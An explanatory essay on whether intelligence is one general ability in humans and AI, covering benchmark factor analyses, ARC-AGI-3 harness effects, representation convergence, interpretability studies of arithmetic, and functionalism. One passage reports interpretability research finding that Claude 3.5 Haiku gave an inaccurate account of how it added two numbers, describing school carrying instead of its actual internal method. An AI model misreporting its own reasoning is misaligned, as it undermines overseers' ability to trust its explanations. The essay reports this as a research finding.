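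The general factor (g) also can't reveal what all people share, because it measures only differences between them. Nearly everyone has two lungs, so the number of lungs explains almost none of the variation in how fast people run, though nobody could run without lungs. Similarly, if everyone's brain used the same algorithm equally well, that algorithm would contribute nothing to g.

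## Does the success of large models show that intelligence is one thing?

Neuroscientists still disagree about how the brain learns, but engineers know how large AI models are trained, and the basic method is simple. They show a neural network an example with the answer hidden, such as a sentence without its next word or a photograph without its label. They compare the network's guess with the answer, change its settings slightly so that the guess would have been better, and repeat this a vast number of times. The same method works for language, images and computer code, but these may still be different skills.

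### The bitter lesson

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) gives the best-known explanation of why such methods beat their rivals. Looking back over 70 years of AI research, Sutton concludes that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". His main reason is that computing keeps getting cheaper. If the amount of computing were fixed, researchers could improve a program only by building in more human knowledge of the subject. According to Sutton, building in knowledge always helps at first, but progress then levels off, and other researchers do better by using search or learning with far more computing.

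His examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In the 1970s, the US military research agency DARPA sponsored a speech recognition competition. Some entrants built knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract into their programs. They lost to statistical programs that contained much less of this knowledge and did much more calculation.

The winning systems still contained some human knowledge. Deep Blue used largely hand-written scoring criteria, and Sutton mentions that modern vision networks keep a few built-in assumptions, such as that an object looks much the same wherever it appears in a picture. The No Free Lunch theorems would lead us to expect this. Sutton's history shows that researchers usually build in too much knowledge, but it doesn't show that they could build in none.

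The success of large models also doesn't show that thinking is simple. Sutton calls the contents of minds "tremendously, irredeemably complex", which is why he wants researchers to build in only the methods for discovering those contents. In his view, those methods can be short even though what they learn can't be. They also aren't a single algorithm, because search and learning are both large families of algorithms.

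So the success of a single training method reveals little about the learned procedure, which is what the network does after training. AlphaZero's one method produced separate networks for chess and Go. A single network that handles many subjects is better evidence of a shared procedure, but it could still work like the 10,000 specialists and their dispatcher, combined in one file. Training favours a shared procedure when two subjects have a common structure, because sharing leaves more of the network free for other things. When they don't, the network can learn a separate procedure for each. Researchers can investigate which has happened by examining the network's internal workings or by testing which abilities are correlated.

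### One number for many benchmarks

A benchmark is a standard set of tasks for comparing AI models. The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's *Overview* lists 41 benchmarks, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out the statistics behind the index. The approach comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who took different exams.

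Each model has a capability, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives this formula for a model's expected score:

```
score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))
```

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly the score changes around that point. For example, WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and the ARC-AGI puzzles both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. A model with a capability of 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI. A model at 150 should score 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI.

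A computer fits the capabilities, difficulties and slopes to all the known scores at once. This makes it possible to compare two models that were never given the same test, as long as scores from other models link the tests. The units are arbitrary, like degrees of temperature, and Epoch AI sets them by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

The formula would give every model one number even if its abilities had nothing in common, so the index is evidence that they are related only if that number predicts scores well. If benchmarks were mostly unrelated, the predictions would be poor, but Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that they match actual scores very well. Epoch AI also found a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different ones. A model's rank on a coding test therefore predicts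 its rank on a mathematics test nearly as well as it predicts its rank on another coding test.

However, the index mostly covers systems that companies designed to do many things. To be included, a model needs at least four benchmark scores that are neither very low nor very high, so a chess program would never qualify. Epoch AI's *FAQ* warns that highly specialised models can get a low score despite being very good in their own field. The correlations therefore describe general-purpose models, and we can't infer that every capable machine would show the same pattern.

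### How much does one factor explain?

Researchers have also applied the psychologists' methods for finding g to AI, with models in place of people. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) stresses that this analogy is mathematical and not cognitive. Many of the analyses calculate the first principal component, which is the weighted total of the scores that accounts for as much of the variation between models as possible. If there are K benchmarks and every pair has a correlation of r, its share of the variation is

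```
(1 + (K − 1) × r) / K
```

The first principal component of five uncorrelated benchmarks explains 1/5 of the variance, so a share of 20% would not be evidence of a common factor. If every pair of benchmarks correlates at 0.71, the share is 3.84/5, or about 77%.

The early results were mixed. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) recounts that the first analysis of this kind, by Ryan Burnell and colleagues in 2023, found separate factors for comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. In 2024 Ilić and Gignac found a single factor that accounted for 65.6% of the variance. These results conflict less than they seem to, because in the 2023 study comprehension correlated at 0.51 with reasoning and 0.43 with language modelling. Factors that overlap this much can look like one factor in another analysis.

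Recent figures are mostly higher. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) found that the first component accounts for 79.4% of the variance among leading models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor accounts for 75% across 156 models and ten benchmarks. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found 90%, though only for 19 models and five benchmarks. In Epoch AI's larger and more varied collection, the figure was about half, close to that for human mental tests.

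These figures may be high because newer models are better at almost everything, which would make any two benchmarks correlate even if a different team had worked on each skill. Epoch AI acknowledges this problem, and Krakauer tried to correct for it by subtracting from each score the value expected from the model's release date. The first component's share fell from 90% to 77%, and the remaining correlations were still all positive, with an average of 0.71. Release date therefore explains part of the factor, but far from all of it.

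Size explains another part. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 4,000 openly available models and found a strong general factor that rises steadily with the number of settings in the network. This makes the factor resemble processor speed in the example of the hundred laptops. A bigger network might use one better procedure for everything, or it might have room for better versions of many unrelated procedures. Many of the models are also modified copies of a few originals, which is like testing intelligence on a handful of large families. Hardy and colleagues allowed for this in part of their analysis, and the link with size remained.

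Shared training data is harder to rule out. A student who has read ten times as many books as another will probably do better in both history and chemistry, even without a single method for both subjects. Developers train their models on overlapping collections of text from the internet, and they usually train the better models on more of it. Krakauer lists this as a possible cause of the correlations, and correcting for release dates doesn't rule it out. Epoch AI suggests finding a benchmark that measures something unusual and checking whether it also follows the general factor. But outsiders don't know what was in the training data, so they can't tell what would be unusual.

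The choice of benchmarks matters as well. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* treats its 75% partly as a criticism of current testing, because it suggests that many benchmarks measure the same thing. Krakauer's five benchmarks are all questions or exercises that a model can answer in text. Epoch AI's collection also includes understanding videos, operating a computer and running a simulated factory, which may be why its first component is smaller. (The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since Epoch AI had to estimate many missing scores.)

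The general factor is real despite these objections, since someone who knows a model's scores on a few benchmarks can predict its scores on many others. But the objections leave open several explanations for this pattern, and only some of them involve a shared procedure.

### Deep and contingent worlds

Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that would produce roughly the same benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, a single ability determines how well a model does on seemingly unrelated tasks, so a developer who improves that ability improves performance on all those tasks. In the "contingent" world, there are many separate abilities, and each requires its own work. The scores still rise together because customers want all of these abilities and developers fund work on all of them.

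In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), who also described intelligence realism and pluralism, argue that developers can aim for broad ability without believing in a hidden common ability. They imagine engineers building robots to play handball, badminton and polo. One engineer improves the robot's average performance across the three sports. Another assumes that there is a hidden quantity of "athletic intelligence" and tries to increase it, but fails because the sports make incompatible demands. The example shows that broad performance is different from a hidden common ability, but not that the second engineer's approach would fail in AI. Dhar and colleagues stipulate that the sports are incompatible, and we want to know whether mathematics and programming are too.

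Epoch AI found a little evidence for the contingent world in its own data. Besides the general component, it found a weaker one of borderline statistical significance. Models that scored high on this second component were good at tasks such as operating a computer, and relatively bad at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, so Epoch AI called it "Claudiness". Anthropic had concentrated on programming agents, and this didn't make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) likewise found that one factor explained almost 70% of the variance, but that up to three factors were larger than chance would produce.

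Hardy and colleagues provide better evidence, because they looked at what developers had done to each model. Once the researchers had separated out general ability, models trained to follow instructions did much better on a test of following instructions. They also tended to do worse on a test of "soft reasoning", which includes solving murder mysteries, though this result was much less consistent. Larger models had an extra advantage on a test of knowledge, but no clear one on two difficult tests of reasoning. If there were only one ability, training and size would not have these different effects after it was separated out.

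Krakauer also claims to have found trade-offs, but this evidence is weaker. When he removed the general component from his five benchmarks, seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, and the average was −0.24. He concludes that gains in one ability come at the expense of another. But if a teacher takes five marks for each student and subtracts the student's average from each, the five differences must add up to zero, so when one is high, others have to be low. If the differences all vary equally, their average correlation is −1/4. Krakauer's general component gives the five benchmarks nearly equal weight, so removing it is almost the same as subtracting an average, and −0.24 is about what one would expect without trade-offs.

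The pattern within the leftovers could still be meaningful. The leftovers for advanced mathematics correlated with those for advanced science, and the leftovers for school arithmetic correlated with those for programming. But the first correlation fell from 0.92 among models from 2023 and early 2024 to 0.13 among models from the next six months. With only seven models in each group, it is hard to say whether the models had changed or the numbers were just noisy.

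### Strange intelligence

Some philosophers think it is a mistake to look for a single scale of intelligence. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. It is more general if it covers more goals and environments. There are many of both, and there is no correct way to classify or weight them. One model of intelligence could give a system a score of 3.56, while an equally plausible model could give it a very different score.

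Chilson and Schwitzgebel call human intelligence "familiar" and AI "strange", meaning that AI combines abilities and weaknesses in ways that people don't. So they think strange mistakes alone show very little. For example, engineers can alter a photograph so slightly that people see no difference, yet a network that recognised the original gets the altered one wrong. Critics take this as proof that the network never understood anything. Chilson and Schwitzgebel reply that the network may be responding consistently to features that people can't see, and that nobody concludes that people lack general intelligence because they fall for optical illusions. The same reasoning applies to successes. A high score on an IQ test may indicate other abilities in humans, but we can't assume that it does in a machine.

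They are right that any exact scale involves arbitrary choices, but, as with Majumdar's sets of tasks, the weighting matters mainly when each system is better at different things. Suppose a person scores 60 on each of two tests and a model scores 95 and 20. The model comes out ahead only if the first test counts for more than about 53% of the total. Comparisons between language models seldom raise this problem, because their scores on different tests are highly correlated, but comparisons between a model and a human often do. Chilson and Schwitzgebel partly allow for this when they say that a single scale loses a lot of information to the extent that the correlations are weak. So the Epoch Capabilities Index can be a reasonable way to rank language models and still be a poor guide to whether any of them is "smarter than a human".

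### The same model at 62.7% and 99.9%

In July 2026, OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol looked like a clear example of strange intelligence. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), it had solved longstanding open problems in mathematics but scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple puzzle games. The games come without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. The score depends on how many actions a player needs compared with humans, who can solve all the games.

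OpenAI blamed much of the low score on the harness, the software that shows the game to the model and passes on its moves. The harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again. When the record of the game became too long, the harness also deleted the oldest part. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester scored 48%. OpenAI had an obvious interest in this explanation, but the organisation that runs the benchmark soon found a larger effect.

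ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores for OpenAI's next flagship model in September 2026. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. It scored 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for preserving its reasoning and condensing long conversations. These are the best scores for each harness, but only the 62.7% came at the maximum reasoning setting, where the second harness scored 98.6%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Astra scored 34 points higher in the second harness with reasoning switched off than in the first with maximum reasoning.

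These results are a reason to be cautious about examples of uneven ability. In the same standard harness, the best score from an OpenAI model rose from 7.8% to 62.7% in a few months, so a weakness that seems inherent to a machine may just be the next thing its developers work on. Part of the weakness was also outside the network. ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is AGI, since the games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike most of life. But at the maximum setting in the second harness, Astra needed fewer actions than the typical human player on 96% of levels.

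It is also unclear which of the two scores measures Astra's intelligence, since the network was the same both times. ARC Prize defends the standard harness on the grounds that it treats all companies' models alike and that a future AGI should be able to manage with only its own notes. Krakauer would presumably prefer the other one, because he argues that testing a model without its usual tools is like testing a literate person who isn't allowed to write anything down. He concludes that intelligence belongs to the individual and its tools together.

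A Turing machine's table of rules can't add two numbers without a tape to write on, but nobody would call the table bad at arithmetic for that reason. Likewise, a network that loses its reasoning after every move is missing part of what it needs to carry out a long procedure. We should test the network together with its memory and tools to find out what the whole system can do, and keep those additions as simple and constant as possible to find out what training put into the network. If an algorithm solves these games, it includes the steps for storing and retrieving earlier results, and some of those steps are in ordinary software that people wrote.

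The result gives realists some support, because preserving the model's reasoning helped with a wide variety of games without adding any knowledge of them. But process overlap theory would also predict this. Memory could be a bottleneck for many different procedures, so removing that bottleneck would improve them all.

### Predictions about the next models

Realists and pluralists should both expect the next generation of models to score higher on most benchmarks, since developers are spending money on all of them. They should disagree about tasks that developers haven't spent money on. If a developer adds a lot of training in mathematics and nothing else, a realist should expect the model to get better at planning a journey, interpreting a contract and playing an unfamiliar game. A pluralist should expect improvement in physics and perhaps programming, but little or none in most other subjects.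 A company could test this by training two copies of a model, giving only one the extra mathematics, and comparing them on tasks that outsiders chose in advance and kept secret.

Realists and pluralists should also disagree about new benchmarks. A realist should expect a model's general score to predict its results on a very unusual test nearly as well as on a familiar one, and the first factor to remain large as tests become more varied. A pluralist should expect the prediction to get worse the further a test is from anything in the training data, and more factors like Claudiness to appear as companies specialise. Krakauer thinks this has begun, because the first component's share fell from 92% to 77% between his two groups of seven models. He reports 64% for the four models after that, but says four is too few for a statistical test.

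The history so far partly supports both sides. Epoch AI notes that early language models, trained only to predict the next word of fairly unselected text, overtook specialised programs at many language tasks, as a realist would expect. But developers now invest heavily in specialised training data for particular industries, which would be strange if improving one ability improved them all. Still, this data might only speed up the arrival of skills that would have come anyway.

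The most committed pluralists would reject these tests, because they deny that different intelligences can be meaningfully compared. Most people who doubt that intelligence is one thing make the weaker claim that abilities are largely separate, and the tests could count against that. The tests would be weaker evidence for a single algorithm, because training in one subject can help with others that are done differently. Learning algebra helps people with both physics and economics, though the steps differ, and extra training in mathematics could help a network in the same way.

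## Do separately trained systems learn the same representations and procedures?

Test scores can't show whether two networks solve a problem in the same way, so some researchers compare what happens inside them. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known claim from this research, that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality.

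The Platonic Representation Hypothesis is named after Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real things. Photographs and sentences are like the shadows, and large networks supposedly recover the reality that produces them. The Platonic Form in this hypothesis, if there is one, is a pattern of the world and not of intelligence, so the hypothesis could be true even if the single-algorithm thesis is false.

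### Comparing networks by their neighbours

In this research, a representation is a function that turns each input into a list of numbers, called an embedding. One version of DINOv2, an image network from Meta, turns a photograph into 768 numbers, and a language model likewise turns a caption into a list of numbers. Researchers can compare two networks by checking which inputs have similar embeddings in each. Comparing the lists directly is pointless because the seventh number in one network's list has no counterpart in the other's.

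Huh and colleagues did this with 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. For each picture they found the ten other pictures with the closest embeddings, and for its caption the ten closest captions. They counted the items that appeared on both lists. If a picture of a lighthouse and its caption have three neighbours in common, that item scores 0.3. The score for the two networks is the average over all the items. Two unrelated networks would score about 0.01.

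Language models that were better at predicting text shared more neighbours with image networks, even though most of the image networks had never been trained on text. Image networks also resembled each other more if they did well on a wider range of tasks. But the highest score between language and vision was about 0.16, or 1.6 shared neighbours out of ten. Huh and colleagues leave open whether this score reflects poor agreement or strong agreement obscured by noise.

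They also cite a 2015 experiment in which Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi joined the early layers of one image network to the later layers of another, with a simple adjustment in between, and the combined network still worked well. They also cite evidence that models trained only on text arrange colours roughly as people perceive them, with orange between red and yellow.

The researchers expect convergence for three reasons. Each task a network must perform rules out some representations, so a network that performs many tasks has fewer to choose from. A bigger network is more likely to be able to express the best of those that remain. Networks also tend to find simple solutions, so a big one is unlikely to use its extra capacity on an unusual representation.

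They also prove that certain networks converge in an idealised world. These networks learn embeddings in which the similarity of two events depends on how often the events occur close together:

```
similarity(a, b) = log [ P(a and b close together) / (P(a) × P(b)) ]
```

If lightning and thunder occur together 50 times as often as they would by chance, their similarity is log 50, or about 3.9. The similarity is the same whether the network sees pictures or words, provided that every event has exactly one picture and exactly one word. Real data don't meet this condition. Huh and colleagues admit that no description fully conveys a total solar eclipse and that a belief in the freedom of speech is hard to photograph.

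### Does the agreement depend on how one measures it?

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found two reasons bigger networks can score as more similar even when their representations are no more alike. Some similarity measures rise with the length of the embeddings, even if the numbers in them are random. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. A network with 32 layers and one with 12 have 384 pairs of layers, so some pair will probably match fairly well by chance.

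To correct for this, they repeatedly shuffled the captions among the pictures, measured the similarity each time, and then counted only similarity above a level that the shuffled data rarely exceeded. The correction reduced the correlation between one popular measure of overall similarity and the quality of the language model from 0.86 to 0.45. For shared neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks are converging on which things are near each other but not on how far apart they are. They call this the "Aristotelian" hypothesis and regard it as a refinement of the Platonic one.

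Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that the correction can remove the trend in overall similarity because of how it treats the best match among the layers. They consider it open whether networks converge overall. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that the measures differ in what they compare as well as in scale. A list of neighbours records only their order, while many other measures depend on distances.

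Small samples are a bigger problem. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, point out that among 1,024 pictures, two networks may agree on the nearest neighbour of a car because there are hardly any other vehicles. With millions of pictures, the image network can find a car photographed from the same angle, while the language model finds a caption about the same make of car. When the researchers increased the number of candidates from 1,024 to 15 million, agreement between image and language networks on the ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of image networks and pairs of language models scored between 0.35 and 0.62, so the measure could still detect agreement.

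A score of 0.008 is still about 12,000 times the score expected by chance with so many candidates. But Koepke and colleagues are right that two networks with the same representation should agree about fine details too. When they set the number of neighbours at 1% of the collection, agreement stayed stable as the collection grew. Language and image networks therefore seem to share broad categories but arrange the details differently.

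A short caption omits most of what is in a picture, so Koepke and colleagues tested whether language and image networks would agree more with captions of up to 500 words, written by an AI model. Longer captions helped, but the benefit ran out by 100 to 250 words. Even then, on a measure that compares how two networks rank all pairs of items by similarity, language and image networks reached only 51% to 58% of the agreement between image networks. The researchers also found that recent language models aren't correspondingly closer to DINOv2, though they reason much better than those Huh and colleagues used.

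The answer also depends on what counts as "the same" representation. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that nobody can assess the hypothesis without specifying this. Suppose two embeddings count as the same if some linear formula turns one into the other. With 500 pictures and 768 numbers per picture, matching each of the second embedding's coordinates means solving 500 equations with 768 unknowns, which nearly always have an exact solution, even if the second embedding is random. If the distances between pictures must match exactly instead, practically no two networks will count as the same.

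Even when these measures show that networks agree with each other, they can't show that the networks agree with reality. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) connects this to a long-standing philosophical problem. If something in a network responds to horses and also to the paddocks they usually stand in, correlations can't determine whether it represents horses or "horses or paddocks". Two networks trained on the tank photographs in the Dreyfus brothers' story could agree perfectly because both had learned to recognise the weather rather than tanks.

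### The hypothesis as a theorem

In *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, Balestriero and LeCun (2026) say they have turned the hypothesis into a theorem. A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) is a network that learns to give similar embeddings to two inputs its designers have paired as views of the same thing, such as two captions for one photograph. A second part of the training prevents it from giving every input the same embedding.

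The theorem makes four main assumptions:

- The world has a finite number of states, and each kind of data shows every state differently, so that no information about the state is lost.
- The pairs used to train each network connect the same states equally often.
- Each network finds the best possible solution, as it might with unlimited data and perfect training.
- There is only one best solution, apart from rotations and reflections of it.

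It follows that for every kind of data m and every state z,

```
f_m(g_m(z)) = Q_m h(z)
```

Here g_m turns the state into a photograph or a caption, f_m is the trained network, h is an embedding common to all the networks, and Q_m is a rotation or reflection. The proof is that replacing states with photographs or captions only renames them, so the networks have the same mathematical problem to solve and therefore the same solution.

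Suppose the world consists of four equally common scenes: a beach, a harbour, a kitchen and a bathroom. A network has to give each scene a single number, with an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and its training pairs the beach with the harbour and the kitchen with the bathroom. The best solution is +1 for the beach and the harbour and −1 for the two rooms, or the reverse. A network for photographs and a network for captions would both find it. But if the captions paired the beach with the kitchen, perhaps because people eat in both, the caption network would give those two the same number, and swapping its plus and minus signs would not make it agree with the photograph network.

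The theorem depends mostly on its assumption about pairs, which sets a common standard of what belongs with what. It shows that networks trained to the same standard will learn the same embedding. Balestriero and LeCun also prove a limit on how far two networks can differ if their pairs are similar but not identical. They acknowledge that real photographs and captions lose information and that none of their experiments meets the theorem's assumptions exactly.

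The theorem doesn't cover ordinary language models, which learn by predicting the next word or piece of a word. Balestriero and LeCun show that this training has a similar form, since it pairs the start of a document with what follows. They think it wastes part of the embedding on an author's wording and style, which no image network could match. According to Balestriero and LeCun, an earlier proof in Ziyin and Chuang's *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* (2025) covers only deep linear networks, which are much simpler than the ones people use.

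Balestriero and LeCun's experiments partly support their explanation. They trained a small text network on descriptions of 940 million web images, pairing descriptions of the same image. It scored a record 0.184 on the original test with DINOv2, though that means fewer than two neighbours in ten matched. A network of the same size that learned from the same texts by predicting the next word scored 0.111, and Qwen2.5-72B, a language model more than 600 times larger, scored 0.154. However, an AI system that could see the images had written two of the three descriptions of each one. When the researchers replaced these with paraphrases made from text alone, the score in a smaller experiment fell from 0.107 to 0.060.

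### Translation without a dictionary

If two embeddings differ only by a rotation, it may be possible to find the rotation without any examples of matching items. Similarly, someone with two maps of the same cities, one turned sideways and without names, can match the cities by their pattern of distances.

*Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025), by Rishi Jha and colleagues, describes vec2vec, a similar method for text that learns to translate one network's embeddings into another's without seeing the same text embedded by both. The translated embedding was closest to that of the correct text 99% of the time for one pair of networks and 95% for another. Without translation, the correct text ranked about 4,100th on average. This is better evidence of shared structure than a neighbour score, because the translation works well enough to use. But these networks had all learned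 from text, and Koepke and colleagues agree that networks trained on the same kind of data can be very similar.

Matching images to text is a harder test. *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone* (2026), by Dominik Schnaus and colleagues, reports that geometry alone can produce a coarse alignment between them. Balestriero and LeCun repeated the experiment with DINOv2 and the language model Qwen3-8B, without supplying any information about which pictures went with which words. The resulting map sorted photographs into ten classes, such as frogs and lorries, with 83% accuracy, compared with 10% by chance.

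Finding the exact caption for a picture is much harder. Balestriero and LeCun tried this on a smaller collection with several text networks, including a small language model. The networks trained in the usual ways chose the right caption out of 1,000 at most 0.3% of the time. Balestriero and LeCun's own network averaged 16%, though its results varied a lot from run to run. So ordinary language models and image networks have enough in common for a program to match pictures of frogs with the word "frog", but usually not enough to match a particular picture of a frog with its caption.

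### The clock and the pizza

In Marr's terms, an embedding is a representation, not the algorithm that works on it. Two people can both use Arabic numerals but multiply by different methods. The networks in these comparisons can't be using the same procedure from start to finish, since one starts with pixels and the other with words. They could still process their embeddings in similar ways, but comparing the embeddings doesn't show whether they do.

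The clearest example comes from networks that learned modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock face, where 10 + 5 = 3. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues found that a small network represented each number as a point on a circle and added two numbers by adding their angles.

On a twelve-hour clock, each hour is 30°, so 10 is at 300° and 5 is at 150°. The network stores each point as two coordinates, the cosine and sine of its angle. These are (0.5, −0.866) for 10 and (−0.866, 0.5) for 5. It then combines them with the formulas for adding angles:

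```
cos(A + B) = cos A × cos B − sin A × sin B = −0.433 + 0.433 = 0
sin(A + B) = sin A × cos B + cos A × sin B =  0.75  + 0.25  = 1
```

The point (0, 1) is at 90°, which is 3 o'clock. The network scores each possible answer by how close it is to this point, and 3 gets the highest score.

Later in 2023, Ziqian Zhong and colleagues found that some networks trained on the same task used another algorithm, which they called the "pizza". It also places the numbers on a circle, but takes the point halfway between them instead of adding their angles. For 10 and 5, the halfway point is (−0.183, −0.183), on the diagonal line through the centre of the circle. Every other pair that adds up to 3, such as 1 and 2 or 6 and 9, also has its halfway point on that line. The answer therefore depends on which line through the centre the point is on, and these lines divide the circle like the cuts in a pizza.

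The pizza algorithm doesn't need to multiply the coordinates of one number by those of the other, but it fails when the numbers are opposite each other on the clock, as 10 and 4 are. Their halfway point is the centre, which is on every line, so it doesn't identify the answer. A network can avoid this by using several circles with the numbers in different orders, so that numbers opposite on one circle aren't opposite on another. The clock algorithm doesn't have this weakness, so researchers can tell the two apart by checking whether a network is less confident about numbers that are nearly opposite. This is an example of Marr's point that different algorithms fail in different ways.

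The algorithm a network learned depended on its design. Zhong and colleagues varied how much the network used attention, a mechanism that lets a network weight one input according to another. With ordinary attention, it learned the clock algorithm. When they fixed the attention so that the network could only average its inputs, it learned the pizza algorithm. Some networks used several procedures at once. Networks can therefore learn different algorithms even with the same task, the same kind of training and the same circular representation.

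In 2025 Gavin McCracken and colleagues disputed this, arguing that all these networks carry out the same algorithm at a more abstract level, similar to a method for finding a number from its remainders. For example, 3 is the only hour on the clock that leaves a remainder of 0 when divided by 3 and a remainder of 3 when divided by 4. Each circle in a network narrows down the answer, and together the circles identify it. Later that year, Gabriela Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also concluded that networks with fixed attention and networks with ordinary attention use the same algorithm, because their representations have equivalent shapes.

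The difference between the clock and pizza algorithms may be smaller than it looked. But the more abstractly an algorithm is described, the more systems will fit the description. Bubble sort and merge sort both "compare items and rearrange them until they are in order", but they aren't equally fast. And if every network does learn the same method for modular addition, that is probably because the method suits the problem's circular structure, and other problems have different structures.

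### How language models add

Large language models learn arithmetic from ordinary text along with everything else, so they are a better test of whether training produces a general procedure. In 2024 Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues studied several models and concluded that they do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics" rather than by memorising the answers or following one algorithm. Individual neurons respond to simple patterns in the question and make certain answers more likely.

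For 226 − 68, for example, one neuron might boost answers between 150 and 180, another answers ending in 8, and a third answers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. Only 158, the correct answer, satisfies all three, though none of these heuristics can subtract. When the researchers switched off the neurons for a particular heuristic, the model mostly got worse at the problems to which that heuristic applied.

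In 2025 Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark reached a different conclusion about some of the same models. They found that the models represent numbers on a helix, which combines a straight line for size with circles for properties such as the last digit, and add them with a version of the clock algorithm. If so, models trained on ordinary text can learn much the same method as tiny networks trained only on modular addition.

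The two findings may be partly compatible. A neuron that responds to a remainder or a range of numbers could be a separate rule of thumb or part of a calculation with circles. Kantamneni and Tegmark looked mainly at adding numbers below 100, and they couldn't fully trace how the models combine two helices into one, so it is too early to say that language models have a general procedure even for addition.

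Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic found something in between when they examined Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025. To add 36 and 59, the model used one path to estimate the size of the answer and another to work out from the final 6 and 9 that it ends in 5. Combining the two gave 95. Yet when the researchers asked how it had done the sum, the model's answer described the school method of carrying the one. It had presumably learned to explain addition from text that people wrote, separately from learning to add.

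The path for 6 and 9 was also active in text that didn't look like arithmetic, such as when the model predicted the year of a journal volume from its number. This is good evidence that a network can reuse a procedure in different contexts. But the procedure only adds the last digits of two numbers, which is a much narrower task than general problem-solving. A model can also follow the school method by writing out each step, or use a calculator program, so one model may have several ways to add.

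### One world, one training method or one algorithm

If future networks agree about the details as well as the broad categories, the simplest explanation would be that they learned about the same world. A chart of a coastline that sailors made with ropes and weights will look a lot like one made from satellite data, because the coast is the same. Nobody would infer that the sailors and the satellite used the same method. A fisherman and a geologist can also use the same chart to solve different problems.

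Agreement could also result from similar training. Companies train most large networks on overlapping data with the same general methods, which Sutton's bitter lesson encourages. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that researchers' preferences and the available hardware may be making networks more alike. But a common training method doesn't guarantee a common procedure, even for modular addition, if Zhong and colleagues are right. A general problem-solver would have to learn many tasks that differ from each other more than two addition problems do.

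Networks can also behave alike without having similar representations, according to two 2025 studies that Koepke and colleagues cite. So agreement at one level doesn't guarantee agreement at another, in either direction. LeCun's views are consistent with this. He thinks general intelligence doesn't exist, yet he helped prove that separately trained networks can learn the same representation.

To support the single-algorithm thesis, researchers would have to compare the steps a network takes on very different problems. They could find the parts a model uses to plan a journey, switch them off, and see whether it also gets worse at planning a proof or a chess attack. If all three tasks depended mainly on the same parts, and on parts with the same function in separately trained models, that would be good evidence for a common procedure. Researchers would also need to check that those parts did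 more than store intermediate results, since many different procedures need memory. So far, they have traced the steps in detail only for small tasks such as addition, and they still disagree about how many algorithms they have found.

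## Can thinking be separated from the body or machine that does it, and run faster?

Researchers disagree about how many algorithms neural networks use for addition, but they all describe those algorithms without mentioning the chips that run them. Many philosophers think people could also describe human thought without mentioning neurons. If so, something other than a brain could do the same thinking, perhaps much faster.

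### Functionalism and the octopus

The philosopher Ned Block explained functionalism with a machine that sells drinks for ten cents and accepts five-cent and ten-cent coins. It has two internal states:

| | Someone inserts five cents | Someone inserts ten cents |
|---|---|---|
| State 1 | Give nothing and go to state 2 | Give a drink and stay in state 1 |
| State 2 | Give a drink and go to state 1 | Give a drink and five cents change, and go to state 1 |

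State 2 means that someone has already paid five cents. The machine could consist of gears, chips or a clerk with a notebook, because state 2 is defined only by what causes it and what it leads to. Functionalists think mental states are defined in the same way. For them, the belief that it is raining is whatever state usually results from seeing rain and leads people who want to stay dry to take an umbrella.

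Hilary Putnam made functionalism popular in the 1960s. His main argument was multiple realisability, the idea that very different physical things can be in the same mental state. An octopus's brain is very different from a human's, but both animals can presumably be hungry, so hunger can't be one particular arrangement of human neurons. In 1974 Jerry Fodor extended the idea to every science other than physics. Banknotes, cheques and strings of shells have no interesting physical property in common, yet economists can state laws about money that cover them all.

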